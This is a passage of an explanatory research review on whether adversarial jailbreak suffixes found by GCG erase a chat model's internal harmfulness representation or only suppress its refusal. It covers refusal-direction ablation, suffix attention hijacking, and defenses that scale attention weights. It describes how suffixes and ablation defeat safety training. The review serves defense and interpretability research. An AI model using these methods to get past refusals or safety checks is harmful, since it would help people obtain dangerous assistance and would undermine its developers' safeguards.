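# Do adversarial suffixes change a model's harmfulness judgment or only its refusal?

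## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, found by automated search, that makes a chat model comply with a harmful request when an attacker appends it to that request. It usually looks like gibberish to a human reader. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous help, and the models mostly do refuse when asked plainly. When the same request has a suffix attached, the same model may begin with "Sure" and go on to answer.

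The suffix leaves the request itself unchanged, so it must change how the model processes the request. Researchers disagree about what changes. The model may no longer represent the suffixed prompt (the request together with its suffix) as harmful, or it may still represent it as harmful but fail to refuse. The answer matters for defense because a detector that reads harmfulness from the model's internal state can catch the attack only if that representation remains.

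The disagreement goes back to two early measurements. A 2023 paper on representation engineering, by Andy Zou and others, reported that suffixes did not significantly alter the internal representation of harmfulness. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that a suffix heavily suppressed an internal direction that controls refusal, and they noted the contrast with the earlier result. They had tested one suffix on one small model. They also conceded that the direction, which they had named for its effect on behavior, might represent something like "harm" or "danger". The two measurements conflict if it does, but both can be right if it represents only refusal.

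### Candidate explanations

The first account, which we call erasure, is that the suffix keeps the model from registering the request as harmful. When the model starts its reply, its internal state resembles the state a harmless request produces, so nothing triggers a refusal.

On the disconnection account, the model still judges the request harmful, but the suffix stops that judgment from triggering a refusal.

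In outweighing, the refusal signal arises as usual, but a stronger push toward compliance overrides it. That push could plausibly come from language models' early training, in which they learn to continue whatever text they get. They learn to decline only later, in safety training. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this kind of competition in a cruder attack, which takes an instruction inviting the model to continue and moves it from inside the user's message to just after it. They switched off individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. The attack succeeded more often without some heads, which they called safety heads, and less often without others, which they called continuation heads. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack worked on 16.0 percent of requests from AdvBench, a standard set of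 harmful requests. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five lowered this to 4.4 percent, and doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2 percent. Deng and colleagues count optimized suffixes among the attacks that exploit the tendency to continue. But they identified these heads using the relocated instruction, so their results don't establish whether suffixes work through the same ones.

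Measuring the strength of the harmfulness and refusal signals just before the reply would tell these accounts apart. Erasure predicts that both signals are weak, disconnection predicts a strong harmfulness signal and a weak refusal signal, and outweighing predicts that both are strong.

Real attacks may well combine these mechanisms. *HARC* (2026) measured three jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safety training), none of them an optimized suffix, and found a different pattern for each. DAN, a role-play prompt, lowered refusal but left harmfulness intact. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, lowered both. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until it gets through, pushed harmfulness below zero while the refusal direction was active, a combination that none of the pure accounts predicts. A single suffixed prompt could also mix the mechanisms,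 with erasure at some tokens or layers and disconnection at others.

### The parts of a chat model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream. The vector starts as a fixed encoding of the token, and every layer of the model adds something to it. This picture comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but all layers read from it and write to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. With h(i, l) for the vector at token i after layer l, the update is

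h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + attention(i, l) + MLP(i, l)

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms the vector at token i without using any other token's vector. Only the attention term brings in information from other tokens. Each layer has many attention heads that run in parallel. For token i, each head assigns weights that sum to one across the tokens it can access, then adds up transformed copies of those tokens' vectors in proportion to the weights. Researchers call the resulting vectors in all these steps activations. The model converts the final vector at the last token of the prompt into probabilities for the first token of the reply.

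That last token comes from the chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that software wraps around the user's message to separate the user's turn from the model's. The markers between the end of the message and the start of the reply are called post-instruction tokens. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) deleted these tokens and gave three models harmful requests from AdvBench. Refusals fell from 100 to 85.3 percent on Llama-2-Chat-7B, from 98 to 81.3 percent on Qwen2-Instruct-7B, and from 96 to 58.9 percent on Llama-3-Instruct-8B. So part of the refusal, and a large part in the Llama 3 model, forms only after the model has read the post-instruction tokens.

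Most of the evidence on suffixes comes from two token positions. One is the last token of the user's message (the "last message token"), which Zhao and colleagues write as t_inst. The other is the last post-instruction token (the "final token"), written as t_post-inst. Both come at or after the end of the request, so they can hold information about all of it.

### Reading and changing activations

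The commonest way to look for a concept in activations is a difference in means. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averages the activations at a chosen layer and token in each set, and subtracts:

v = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

The result is a direction, and researchers can measure a new prompt by its position along it. What the direction captures depends on the token position and prompts used to compute it. The post-instruction tokens give the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, and the last message token gives what Zhao and colleagues call the harmfulness direction.

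This kind of reading always places a prompt nearer to one average or the other, even when the prompt resembles neither, so a prompt with a suffix may be read as "closer to harmless" and still be far from harmless. In *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), prompts with optimized suffixes had a median distance of 7.1, on a measure scaled by the spread of the data, compared with 2.7 for both ordinary harmful prompts and harmless prompts.

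A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether some property can be read from them. The logit lens needs no training. It passes a middle layer's activation through the matrix that normally produces the output words, to show which words are already most likely at that layer.

Steering changes a model's activations to test how its behavior changes. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction, h′ = h + αv, or subtracts the component along it. Arditi and colleagues used both methods to tie their direction to refusal. In 13 open models, adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped refusals of harmful ones. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard a successful intervention as evidence that a direction influences behavior. They warn against taking it for a full explanation, because the added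 vector may disturb several features at once or work through a route the model does not normally use. They add that finding one direction that steers refusal does not show that it is the only form in which the model represents refusal.

### What the search for a suffix optimizes

Most of the suffixes in this literature come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced in July 2023. The method leaves the user's request intact and alters only the tokens after it. It starts from a filler string, uses the model's own gradients to pick out promising token replacements, and keeps those that lower a loss:

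loss = −log p(target opening | prompt with suffix)

The target opening is an affirmative phrase that restates the request, of the form "Sure, here is" followed by what the user asked for. Zou and colleagues relied on the observation that a model that starts this way tends to go on to fulfill the request. They obtained harmful behavior for 99 of 100 test requests on Vicuna, an open chat model. Suffixes found on open models carried over to commercial models of the time, with success rates of up to 84 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1 percent on Claude.

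The loss has no term for harmfulness or refusal, so any internal change that makes the affirmative opening likelier can lower it. The loss doesn't favor erasing the harmfulness judgment over disconnecting it from refusal or outweighing it, so different suffixes could work in different ways. They also differ in strength. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) optimized 1,200 suffixes on the small model Gemma2-2B, each against a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2 percent of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent.

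In Zou and colleagues' objective, the target phrase repeats the request because a suffix could produce a bare "sure" by overriding the request and changing the subject. A suffix that works on many unrelated requests cannot carry their topics itself, so the model has to get the topic of its reply from the request. Such a suffix therefore leaves the model with access to what the user asked.

### What follows from the causal mask

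Part of the question can be answered without an experiment. Typical chat models apply a causal mask, which sets the attention weight from each token to any later token to zero. Each token's starting vector depends only on that token. In every layer, attention at a token uses only the vectors at that token and earlier ones, and the MLP takes as input only the vector at that token. The vector at each token therefore depends, at every layer, only on that token and the ones before it. An adversarial suffix comes after the request, so the activations at every token of the request are identical with and without the suffix.

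The argument has a small exception when the software that splits text into tokens merges the end of the request with the start of the suffix, which changes the request's last token. The argument also applies only to text that comes after the request. Jailbreaks that rewrite the request, or wrap it in a story that begins before it, change what the model computes at the request's tokens.

In a causal language model, a suffix cannot change the activations at the tokens before it. So if harmfulness is readable at the request's own tokens when the model refuses, it is equally readable there when a suffix makes the model comply, and a measurement confirming this would only check the software. A suffix can therefore erase harmfulness information only further along, by keeping it from reaching later tokens or from persisting there.

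The mask also limits how it could do so. Ben-Tov and colleagues write what token i contributes to a later token j, through one attention head, as a product (leaving aside normalization):

contribution = (attention weight from j to i) × (vector at i) × (fixed matrix of that head)

The suffix can change how much attention a head gives each request token, but not the token's vector, which the mask keeps fixed, or the matrix applied to that vector, which was fixed in training. The suffix can also add its own contributions to the head's output. Because suffix tokens attend to the request and later tokens attend to them, they can also pass on a changed representation of the request.

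An attention head's weights sum to one, so any weight on the suffix is taken from the rest of the prompt. Any appended text dilutes attention in this way to some degree, so a sound experiment compares an optimized suffix with a random one of the same length. The effect of ordinary dilution seems to be mild. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a detector that reads harmfulness from the last token lost 1.3 points of F1 (a combined score for misses and false alarms) when the researchers appended 50 harmless tokens to jailbreak prompts, and 4.8 points when they appended 200. A short suffix that turns refusal into compliance presumably has some effect beyond dilution.

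The open question is what the model represents at the suffix tokens, at the post-instruction tokens and in the response. The post-instruction tokens look especially important. Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the template tokens to the suffix in attacks that had succeeded, and the attacks then consistently failed. This shows where the suffix has its influence but not what it changes, since the model could lose either a harmfulness signal or a refusal signal this way.

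For the same reason, the ambiguity of the phrase "last message token" matters. If it means the last token of the original request, adding a suffix cannot change the reading there. If the message includes the suffix, the reading comes from a suffix token and tests whether information about harmfulness has reached tokens after the request.

### Three senses of "judgment"

A model's "harmfulness judgment" can mean information about harmfulness that someone can read from its activations, information about harmfulness that the model uses to produce its response, or its answer when asked whether a request is harmful. Whether a suffix changes the judgment is therefore at least three separate questions.

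The readable sense is the easiest to test. Harmfulness survives a suffix in this sense if a simple probe, applied after the suffix, can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that carry the same suffix. The suffixes must match because otherwise the probe may only be detecting the suffix. If the probe's accuracy falls to chance, that is evidence against survival. However, a probe trained on prompts without suffixes may fail because the suffix has made the activations unlike those it was trained on. It is reasonable to suspect that the information is gone only if a new probe trained on prompts with suffixes also fails.

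*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives two explanations of high probe accuracy that a researcher must rule out before drawing conclusions about the model. The model may not use the information, or the probe may be powerful enough to infer the property from surface cues. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that more complex probes may pick up features the network never uses, so choosing a simple probe reduces the second risk, but it doesn't address the first.

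Testing the used sense requires an intervention. One can remove the harmfulness information at the later tokens, with and without the suffix, and measure how the probability of refusal changes. If removal lowers that probability in both cases, the model still uses harmfulness information under attack, though too weakly to refuse. If removal lowers it only for the plain request, the suffix has broken the link between harmfulness information and refusal, as disconnection predicts. A drop is weaker evidence than no change. According to *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), a model that performs as well after researchers suppress a property did not need that property for the task, but a drop in performance does not prove that the property mattered.

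The gap between readable and used information also appears in prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a monitor reading harmfulness from a small Qwen model caught every harmful prompt under attack and raised no false alarms. But adding the harmfulness direction back into the response did not restore the model's ability to refuse selectively. At the best settings, the model refused between 71 and 83 percent of harmful requests, but also 40 to 50 percent of benign ones. The result establishes that perfect detection by an outside monitor does not guarantee a usable way to control refusal inside the model. It does not quite show that the model had the information and ignored it, because adding the same vector to every prompt makes the benign ones look harmful too, and a model that did rely on the direction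 would then refuse them.

Testing whether harmfulness survives in the stated sense requires asking the model for its judgment. Zhao and colleagues append a question to the request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and instruct the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This separates judgment from refusal, because a model that recognizes harm must reply with a word of agreement. Harmfulness survives in this sense if the model answers "Certainly" to harmful requests with a suffix and "No" to harmless requests with the same suffix. A "No" to a suffixed request that the model called harmful without the suffix would be evidence against survival.

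GCG suffixes are selected to make agreeable openings such as "Certainly" more likely, so when "Certainly" is the correct answer to the harmfulness question, a suffix might produce it merely because it favors such openings. Repeating the question with the two answer words swapped would reveal this. Another difficulty is that the causal mask prevents the suffix from changing the activations of the request before it. The question comes after the suffix, and its tokens can attend directly to those intact activations, so the model may work out whether the request is harmful only when asked. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can recognize the harmfulness of the request when prompted, but not whether harmfulness played any part when the model complied without being asked about it.

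## How suffixes affect the refusal direction and the attention heads that write to it

Asking a model whether a request is harmful shows what it can work out when prompted. Arditi and colleagues instead measured the model's activations without asking, at the final token before its reply. When a harmful request had an adversarial suffix, these activations aligned with the refusal direction about as weakly as they did for a harmless request. They traced part of this change to a few attention heads. How far this shows whether suffixes change the model's harmfulness judgment or only its refusal depends on what the direction represents, and therefore on how they built it.

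### Choosing the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues started from 128 harmful instructions, drawn from AdvBench and two similar collections, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They took the difference in means between the two sets at every layer and every post-instruction token, so a model with 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens yields 160 candidate directions. To choose among them, the researchers tried each candidate r on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They added it to the activations of every token, at the layer it came from. In a separate test they ablated it, which means removing whatever part of an activation lies along it. With r̂ for the candidate scaled to length one:

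h′ = h − r̂(r̂ᵀh)

They ablated at every token and every layer, so that the model could not represent anything along that direction at any point.

Generating full replies for every candidate would have taken too long, so the researchers computed the log-odds that a reply would start with one of the few tokens that typically begin that model family's refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They picked the candidate whose ablation lowered these log-odds most on harmful instructions, subject to three conditions. Adding the candidate had to make refusal more likely than not on harmless instructions, ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged, and it could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might stop refusals merely by blocking the word "I".

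In nine of the 13 models, the selected refusal direction came from the final token. In both Llama 3 models it came from the fifth token from the end, which in their template is the marker that closes the user's message. Zhao and colleagues take their harmfulness direction from the token just before that marker, the last token of the message itself. A direction selected for its control over refusal can therefore come from a position very near the one used to find a harmfulness direction.

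The 13 models ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Without intervention, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark. With the refusal direction ablated, a separate safety classifier flagged unsafe content in their replies. Ablation lowered scores on general benchmarks by less than one percent on average, but all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. Its questions touch on conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

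### One suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat

For the suffix study Arditi and colleagues used the smallest of these models, Qwen 1.8B Chat, whose refusal direction came from the final token at layer 15 of 24. They found one suffix that bypassed refusal on it. They then took 128 harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly, from JailbreakBench and from HarmBench, another standard collection, and ran each request three times: alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a freshly drawn random suffix of the same length. As a baseline they ran 128 harmless requests that the model accepted. In each run they computed the cosine similarity between the final token's activation and the refusal direction, layer by layer:

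cosine = (h · r) / (|h| |r|)

A value of one means the activation points exactly along the direction, and zero means it has no component along that direction.

Harmful requests kept a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction when a random suffix was attached. With the adversarial suffix, the similarity dropped until its curve closely resembled the curve for harmless requests. Any appended text dilutes attention, and gibberish is unlike most of a model's training data, but the random suffix controls for both. If either effect lowered the similarity by itself, the random suffix would have lowered it too. The drop therefore depends on the particular tokens that the search found.

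The cosine similarity between an activation and the refusal direction can fall because the component along that direction shrinks, or because the rest of the activation grows while that component stays the same. The second possibility would fit the outweighing account, and the cosine alone cannot rule it out. Harmful requests with a suffix could also match harmless requests along the refusal direction but differ along every other direction, including one that represents harm.

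### Where the refusal component comes from

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the component of an activation along the refusal direction is a sum too, with one term for each part of the model that writes to the stream (leaving normalization aside):

r̂ · h = r̂ · (starting vector) + sum over heads of r̂ · (head output) + sum over MLPs of r̂ · (MLP output)

Researchers call each such term the direct feature attribution of its component. It measures how much that head or MLP alone adds along the direction. Arditi and colleagues ranked the attention heads by this measure on harmful requests without a suffix and examined the top eight.

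These eight heads wrote much less along the refusal direction with the adversarial suffix than with no suffix or a random one. The comparison with a random suffix helps control for regression to the mean. Heads chosen because they score highest on one set of prompts tend to score lower on any other, so some decline would appear even if the adversarial suffix had no special effect.

The researchers then found that on a plain harmful request, these heads at the final token attend mostly to the request. With the adversarial suffix, much of that attention moved to the suffix tokens, far more than with a random suffix. The causal mask prevents the suffix from changing the request's vectors, so a head can take less from the request only by giving it less weight. The head's total output along the refusal direction dropped, so the suffix tokens evidently add less in that direction than the request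 would have.

This gives a plausible chain from suffix to compliance, but Arditi and colleagues only observed it and did not force attention back to the request to see whether refusal returned. Their measure also counts only what a head writes directly, while a head can also influence refusal through later heads and MLPs that read its output. Heads outside the top eight may behave differently. Finally, the attention pattern in a late layer depends on what earlier layers wrote at the final token, so a shift there may result from an earlier change.

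### Blocking and transplanting the suffix's influence

Ben-Tov and colleagues ran the missing interventions, mostly on Gemma2-2B. In 1,000 successful attacks, blocking attention from the reply's tokens to the suffix rarely made an attack fail, while blocking attention from the template tokens to the suffix, as described earlier, stopped nearly all of them.

With the block in place, nearly all the attacks failed even when the researchers forced the reply to begin with "Sure" or with filler such as white space or random punctuation. When they started the reply with a complete affirmative opening, as in a prefill attack, the block still defeated more than 60 percent of the attacks for most suffixes. So the suffix does more at the template tokens than make an agreeable first word likely, even though the search optimized only for the opening.

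In the reverse experiment, they took 300 pairs of attacks on the same request, one failed and one successful. They copied the attention outputs at the post-instruction tokens, in all layers, from the successful run into the failed one. In most pairs, the failed attack then succeeded. Also copying the outputs at the first few tokens of the reply made slightly more attacks succeed. The post-instruction tokens have the same starting vectors in both runs, and each MLP uses only the vector at its own token, so copying every attention output in effect copies the tokens' entire state. The experiment locates the effect of the attack in a few template tokens, but it doesn't separate the suffix's contribution from the request's, because the copied state includes both.

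To separate them, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score for any stretch of the prompt, at a given layer:

dominance = (contribution of the stretch · total attention output) / |total attention output|²

Here, a stretch's contribution is what all the heads in that layer carry from it to the final token. Scores over all the tokens sum to one, so a stretch's score acts as a share of the attention output, although it can be negative if the stretch works against the total. The researchers computed the score for 30 harmful requests with several kinds of appended text: random strings, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions, demands for a particular greeting, handwritten instructions to agree, and GCG suffixes. In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other kinds, and the request's own share shrank. For one request, which asked for bomb-making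 instructions, the request's share began to fall after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15.

The more dominant suffixes also worked on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between a suffix's average dominance at layer 20 and the share of requests it could jailbreak was 0.55 (95 percent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). This correlation is moderate, so much of the difference between strong and weak suffixes must come from something else. The pattern also appeared among attacks that ended in refusal, so dominance is not just a by-product of the model agreeing to the request.

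Even when the request's share at the final token is close to zero, the reply's tokens can still attend directly to the request's tokens, and so to any information about harm that those tokens hold.

### Displacing the request or adding something else

A suffix could defeat refusal by drawing attention away from the request or by what it contributes to the attention heads' output. The blocking experiment doesn't distinguish between these because it changes both at once. Blocking removes the suffix before the attention weights are normalized, which eliminates the suffix's contribution and redistributes its weight to the rest of the prompt, including the request.

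A defense that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested comes closer. They ranked all the contributions that heads carry from the user's tokens to the template tokens by attention weight and multiplied the top one percent by 0.1. The method works on any prompt and doesn't require knowing where a suffix might begin. On 1,500 attack prompts, chosen so that about 60 percent succeeded without the defense, the success rate fell to 9.3 percent on Gemma2-2B, 16.3 percent on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 23.7 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. The models lost little usefulness, with scores falling by 0.9 to 2.2 points on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and by one point or less on MMLU, a test of knowledge.

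This scaling comes after normalization, so the attention weight taken from the suffix does not return to the request in that layer. Most of the attacks still failed, which suggests that the suffix's own contribution matters and that the attacks do not work only by reducing the information about the request that reaches the final token. This evidence is not conclusive, because weakening the suffix's contribution in an early layer changes how the template tokens attend in later layers, where some attention may return to the request.

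Neither result shows what the suffix contributes. Dominance measures the size of a contribution relative to the total output, not whether it points toward compliance, away from refusal or away from a representation of harm. Ben-Tov and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open which directions the suffix amplifies and what part the MLPs play. They also measured dominance along a difference-in-means direction between failed and successful GCG attacks, and found a similar correlation. Every request in both groups was harmful, so that direction cannot simply reflect a difference between harmful and harmless content. It could still reflect how strongly the model represented a request as harmful after reading the suffix.

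### The average shift under four attacks

Arditi and colleagues had measured one suffix on one model. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, asked whether attacks in general move activations the same way. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Besides GCG they tested PAIR and two further attacks: AutoDAN, which evolves a jailbreak prompt with a genetic algorithm, and a fixed set of handwritten jailbreak templates. They took 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and, for each attack, kept those on which it succeeded. At each layer they computed the average displacement:

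shift = (mean activation on attacked prompts) − (mean activation on the same prompts without the attack)

They compared this shift with the negative of what they call the refusal feature, the difference in mean activations between 500 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. A cosine of one would mean that the attack moves prompts, on average, exactly in the direction from harmful to harmless. As a baseline, they used a direction between two random halves of the same instructions. On all three models, all four attacks produced shifts much better aligned with the negative refusal feature than with this random direction. In plots of the activations, the alignment appeared in every layer except the earliest.

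The cosine between two average shifts measures only whether they point the same way, so an attack that moves prompts a short distance in the right direction would score as well as one that moves them all the way. The comparison also omits failed attacks and random suffixes. Any appended string might push activations somewhat in this direction, but the study of Qwen 1.8B makes that explanation unlikely for GCG.

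Yu and colleagues followed the measurement with an intervention. On prompts where an attack had succeeded, they reset the component along the refusal feature to its average value on the original, unattacked requests:

h′ = h − r̂(r̂ᵀh) + (average component along r̂ on the unattacked requests)

Attack success fell dramatically for all four attacks, with no loss in text quality. This counts against pure outweighing. If an attack left the refusal component at its usual level and overrode it with something stronger, resetting the component to that level would have changed little. The result is weaker evidence about erasure and disconnection. Adding a refusal direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it should produce refusals whether or not the model had registered the request as harmful.

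It is also somewhat unclear which component Yu and colleagues restored. They took activations at the last token of the user's turn, which could be the end of the message (a suffix token under GCG) or the end of the markers that follow it. They also computed a separate direction for every layer, without selecting among them by behavior, as Arditi and colleagues did. Their refusal feature may therefore be a different direction from the one Arditi and colleagues found, and perhaps closer to a representation of harm. Yu and colleagues themselves describe it as a linear predictor of how harmful the input is, interpret the attacks as making malicious prompts look benign, and built a training method on that view.

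### Ten thousand suffixes per model

The largest measurement comes from *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, in which Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied why some suffixes work on requests they were not optimized for. They ran GCG with 100 random seeds on each of 100 JailbreakBench requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model, and tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. This made 990,000 combinations for each of four models: Qwen-2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. A larger language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and it agreed with a human checker on 98.65 percent of a sample of 2,000 replies.

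They split the displacement that a suffix causes into two parts. The suffix push is the drop in the component along the refusal direction v:

push = (h without suffix) · v − (h with suffix) · v

The orthogonal shift is the length of the movement left after removing the part along v. The push is a difference of dot products, so growth of the activation in directions orthogonal to v cannot produce it. Such growth can change a cosine, which makes the cosine in the Qwen 1.8B study ambiguous.

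Ball and colleagues also repeated the cosine plot of Arditi and colleagues for the three most and the three least successful suffixes on each model. The most successful suffixes heavily suppressed alignment with the refusal direction, while the least successful lowered it only marginally. The least successful suffixes are a stricter control than a random string because they came from the same search with the same objective and look like the same kind of gibberish.

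Regressions on the 990,000 combinations measure how strongly each part of the displacement predicts success. The coefficients below give the change in the log-odds of success when a quantity rises by one standard deviation. For each quantity, the first coefficient comes from a model with no other predictors, and the second comes from a joint model that also includes the other part of the displacement and the request's original component along v.

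| Model | Push, alone | Push, joint | Orthogonal shift, alone | Orthogonal shift, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 2.59 | 3.05 | 1.44 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.87 | 3.45 | 0.08 | −0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.56 | 3.61 | 2.54 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.28 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.53 |

In the joint regression, with the other quantities at their averages, one standard deviation more push multiplies the odds of success by about 3 on Llama-3.2-1B and by about 37 on Llama-2-7B. When the orthogonal shift is the only predictor, a larger shift predicts higher odds of success on every model. But suffixes that push hard also tend to produce a larger orthogonal shift, and once the regression accounts for the push, the effect of the shift shrinks on all but one model and turns negative on two. On Vicuna, the request's starting component along the refusal direction matters even more than the push,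 and requests that start with a large component are much harder to jailbreak. Since the push is subtracted from the starting component, the effects of both are consistent with success depending largely on where the prompt ends up along the refusal direction.

The measured quantities account for 69 percent of the variation in success on Qwen-2.5-3B, 59 percent on Llama-2-7B and 50 percent on Vicuna-13B, but only 19 percent on Llama-3.2-1B. Successful transfers were rare on Llama-3.2-1B, so the regression had few successes to fit. Suffixes may also defeat that model partly by some other means. Arditi and colleagues confirmed the refusal direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but the measurements of how suffixes affect it cover only models of up to 13 billion.

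The orthogonal shift is the more interesting of the two quantities for the question of harmfulness, because if a model represents harm along a direction orthogonal to the refusal direction, any movement along it would be part of this shift. But Ball and colleagues recorded only the shift's length, so a suffix that erased the representation of harm could have the same score as one that left it intact and disturbed something irrelevant.

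### Whether the direction represents harm or refusal

It is well established that GCG suffixes shift small open models' activations along the refusal direction. It is much less clear what this shift means, because harm and refusal almost always go together in the prompts used to measure it. In the Qwen 1.8B study, Arditi and colleagues ensured this by keeping only harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. The difference in means between two such groups reflects everything that separates them, including how harmful the request is and whether the model is about to refuse. When a suffix moves a prompt from the harmful group's position to the harmless group's, the model may have stopped representing the request as harmful, or it may still represent it as harmful but no longer be preparing to refuse.

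The interventions do not show whether the direction represents "this request is harmful" or "refuse", because adding it would cause refusals and removing it would stop them either way. In one example from Arditi and colleagues, Gemma 7B with the direction added declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". This response is consistent with both readings. The model may have come to represent yoga as a threat, as its wording suggests, or it may have been pushed into refusing and given danger as the reason because that is the usual reason in the refusals it learned from.

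The attention results are ambiguous in the same way. Arditi and colleagues chose the eight heads by how much they write along this direction, so the heads may carry information about harm from the request to the final token, or they may turn that information into a signal to refuse. In either case, they would write less along the direction when a suffix draws their attention away from the request.

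Researchers have therefore given the direction different names and drawn different conclusions from similar measurements. Arditi and colleagues leave the meaning of theirs open and say it may have no simple interpretation. Ball and colleagues use the same name but describe the direction as capturing the model's internal representation of harmfulness. If they and Yu and colleagues are right that it represents harmfulness, the measurements support erasure, at least at the tokens measured, and still conflict with the 2023 representation engineering result. If the direction represents only refusal, the same measurements fit disconnection.

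Distinguishing a model's harmfulness judgment from its refusal requires prompts on which the two differ, such as harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Testing more suffixes or larger models would not resolve the question as long as the model refuses every harmful prompt.

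## Whether harmfulness can still be read at the end of the user's message

The claim that harmfulness can still be read after a suffix is added is older than the work on the refusal direction. It comes from *Representation Engineering* (2023), which introduced methods for reading and controlling concepts in a model's activations. Andy Zou, who also led the GCG paper, and his co-authors wanted to know whether a jailbroken model complies because it judges the request safe or for some other reason.

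### Readings from Vicuna-13B

The researchers took 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 64 benign ones from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT, and ran them through Vicuna-13B. They paired each harmful instruction with a benign one and subtracted one activation from the other. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. A new prompt's harmfulness reading is the dot product of its activation with that direction, v:

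reading = h · v

On held-out instructions, these readings separated harmful from harmless with over 90 percent accuracy. The researchers tried two attacks, an added instruction to start the answer with "Sure" and a single GCG suffix. Vicuna refused 65 percent of 250 harmful instructions under the first attack and 16 percent under the suffix. The readings stayed over 90 percent accurate under both. The researchers concluded that the model keeps a consistent internal concept of harmfulness and follows harmful instructions for some reason other than classifying them as harmless.

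The method in *Representation Engineering* reads the last token of a prompt template by default, and the template for this task ends with the label that opens the assistant's turn. The description of the experiment mentions no other position, so the researchers probably read that token. If they did, the causal mask does not guarantee their result, because that token comes after the suffix.

At the same position, Arditi and colleagues later found suffixed prompts almost indistinguishable from harmless ones along the refusal direction. They noted a contrast with the Vicuna result because both teams had built their directions from harmful and harmless instructions.

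The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the strength of a signal can fall a lot while its accuracy barely changes. Suppose readings average 10 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and the cutoff is 5. A suffix that lowers the harmful readings to 6 removes 40 percent of the signal but leaves the accuracy almost unchanged. The researchers' description also doesn't make clear whether they added the suffix to the harmless instructions. If they did, the suffix could have shifted both groups by the same amount without narrowing the gap. Arditi and colleagues compared suffixed harmful requests with harmless requests that had no suffix, so the same shift would have appeared as a loss in their plot.

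Another possible explanation for the Vicuna result is that the direction partly reflects which dataset the instructions came from. AdvBench consists of short commands in a uniform style, while ShareGPT contains whatever users typed. A direction fitted to the contrast between them could pick up style as well as harm, and adding a suffix doesn't change the style of the original request.

*Representation Engineering* also contains evidence that such readings depend on which token is used. In a separate task, the researchers read from Llama-2-Chat-7B how happy a described scenario was, with and without a misleading hint in the prompt. The hint lowered accuracy from 79.2 to 67.8 percent at the last token, but only from 76.5 to 74.6 percent at the token for "happiness", five places earlier. So a concept can stay readable at one token while the reading a few tokens later degrades.

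### Harmful requests that get answers and harmless ones that get refusals

Zhao and colleagues focused on the choice of token, comparing the last token of the user's message with the final input token in Llama-2-Chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. They tested both positions with harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses, which earlier studies had left out.

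These prompts contained no jailbreak. The harmless requests that models refused came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions with alarming words. Llama 3 declined to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a question about trading. Harmful requests that models accepted were harder to find, since the models refuse almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench. Zhao and colleagues therefore added Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 classes of unsafe request, because models often accept requests from some of these classes.

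At each layer and each of the two positions, they averaged the activations of ordinary prompts in two groups, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. They then measured which average an unusual prompt was closer to:

s = cos(h, average of refused harmful) − cos(h, average of accepted harmless)

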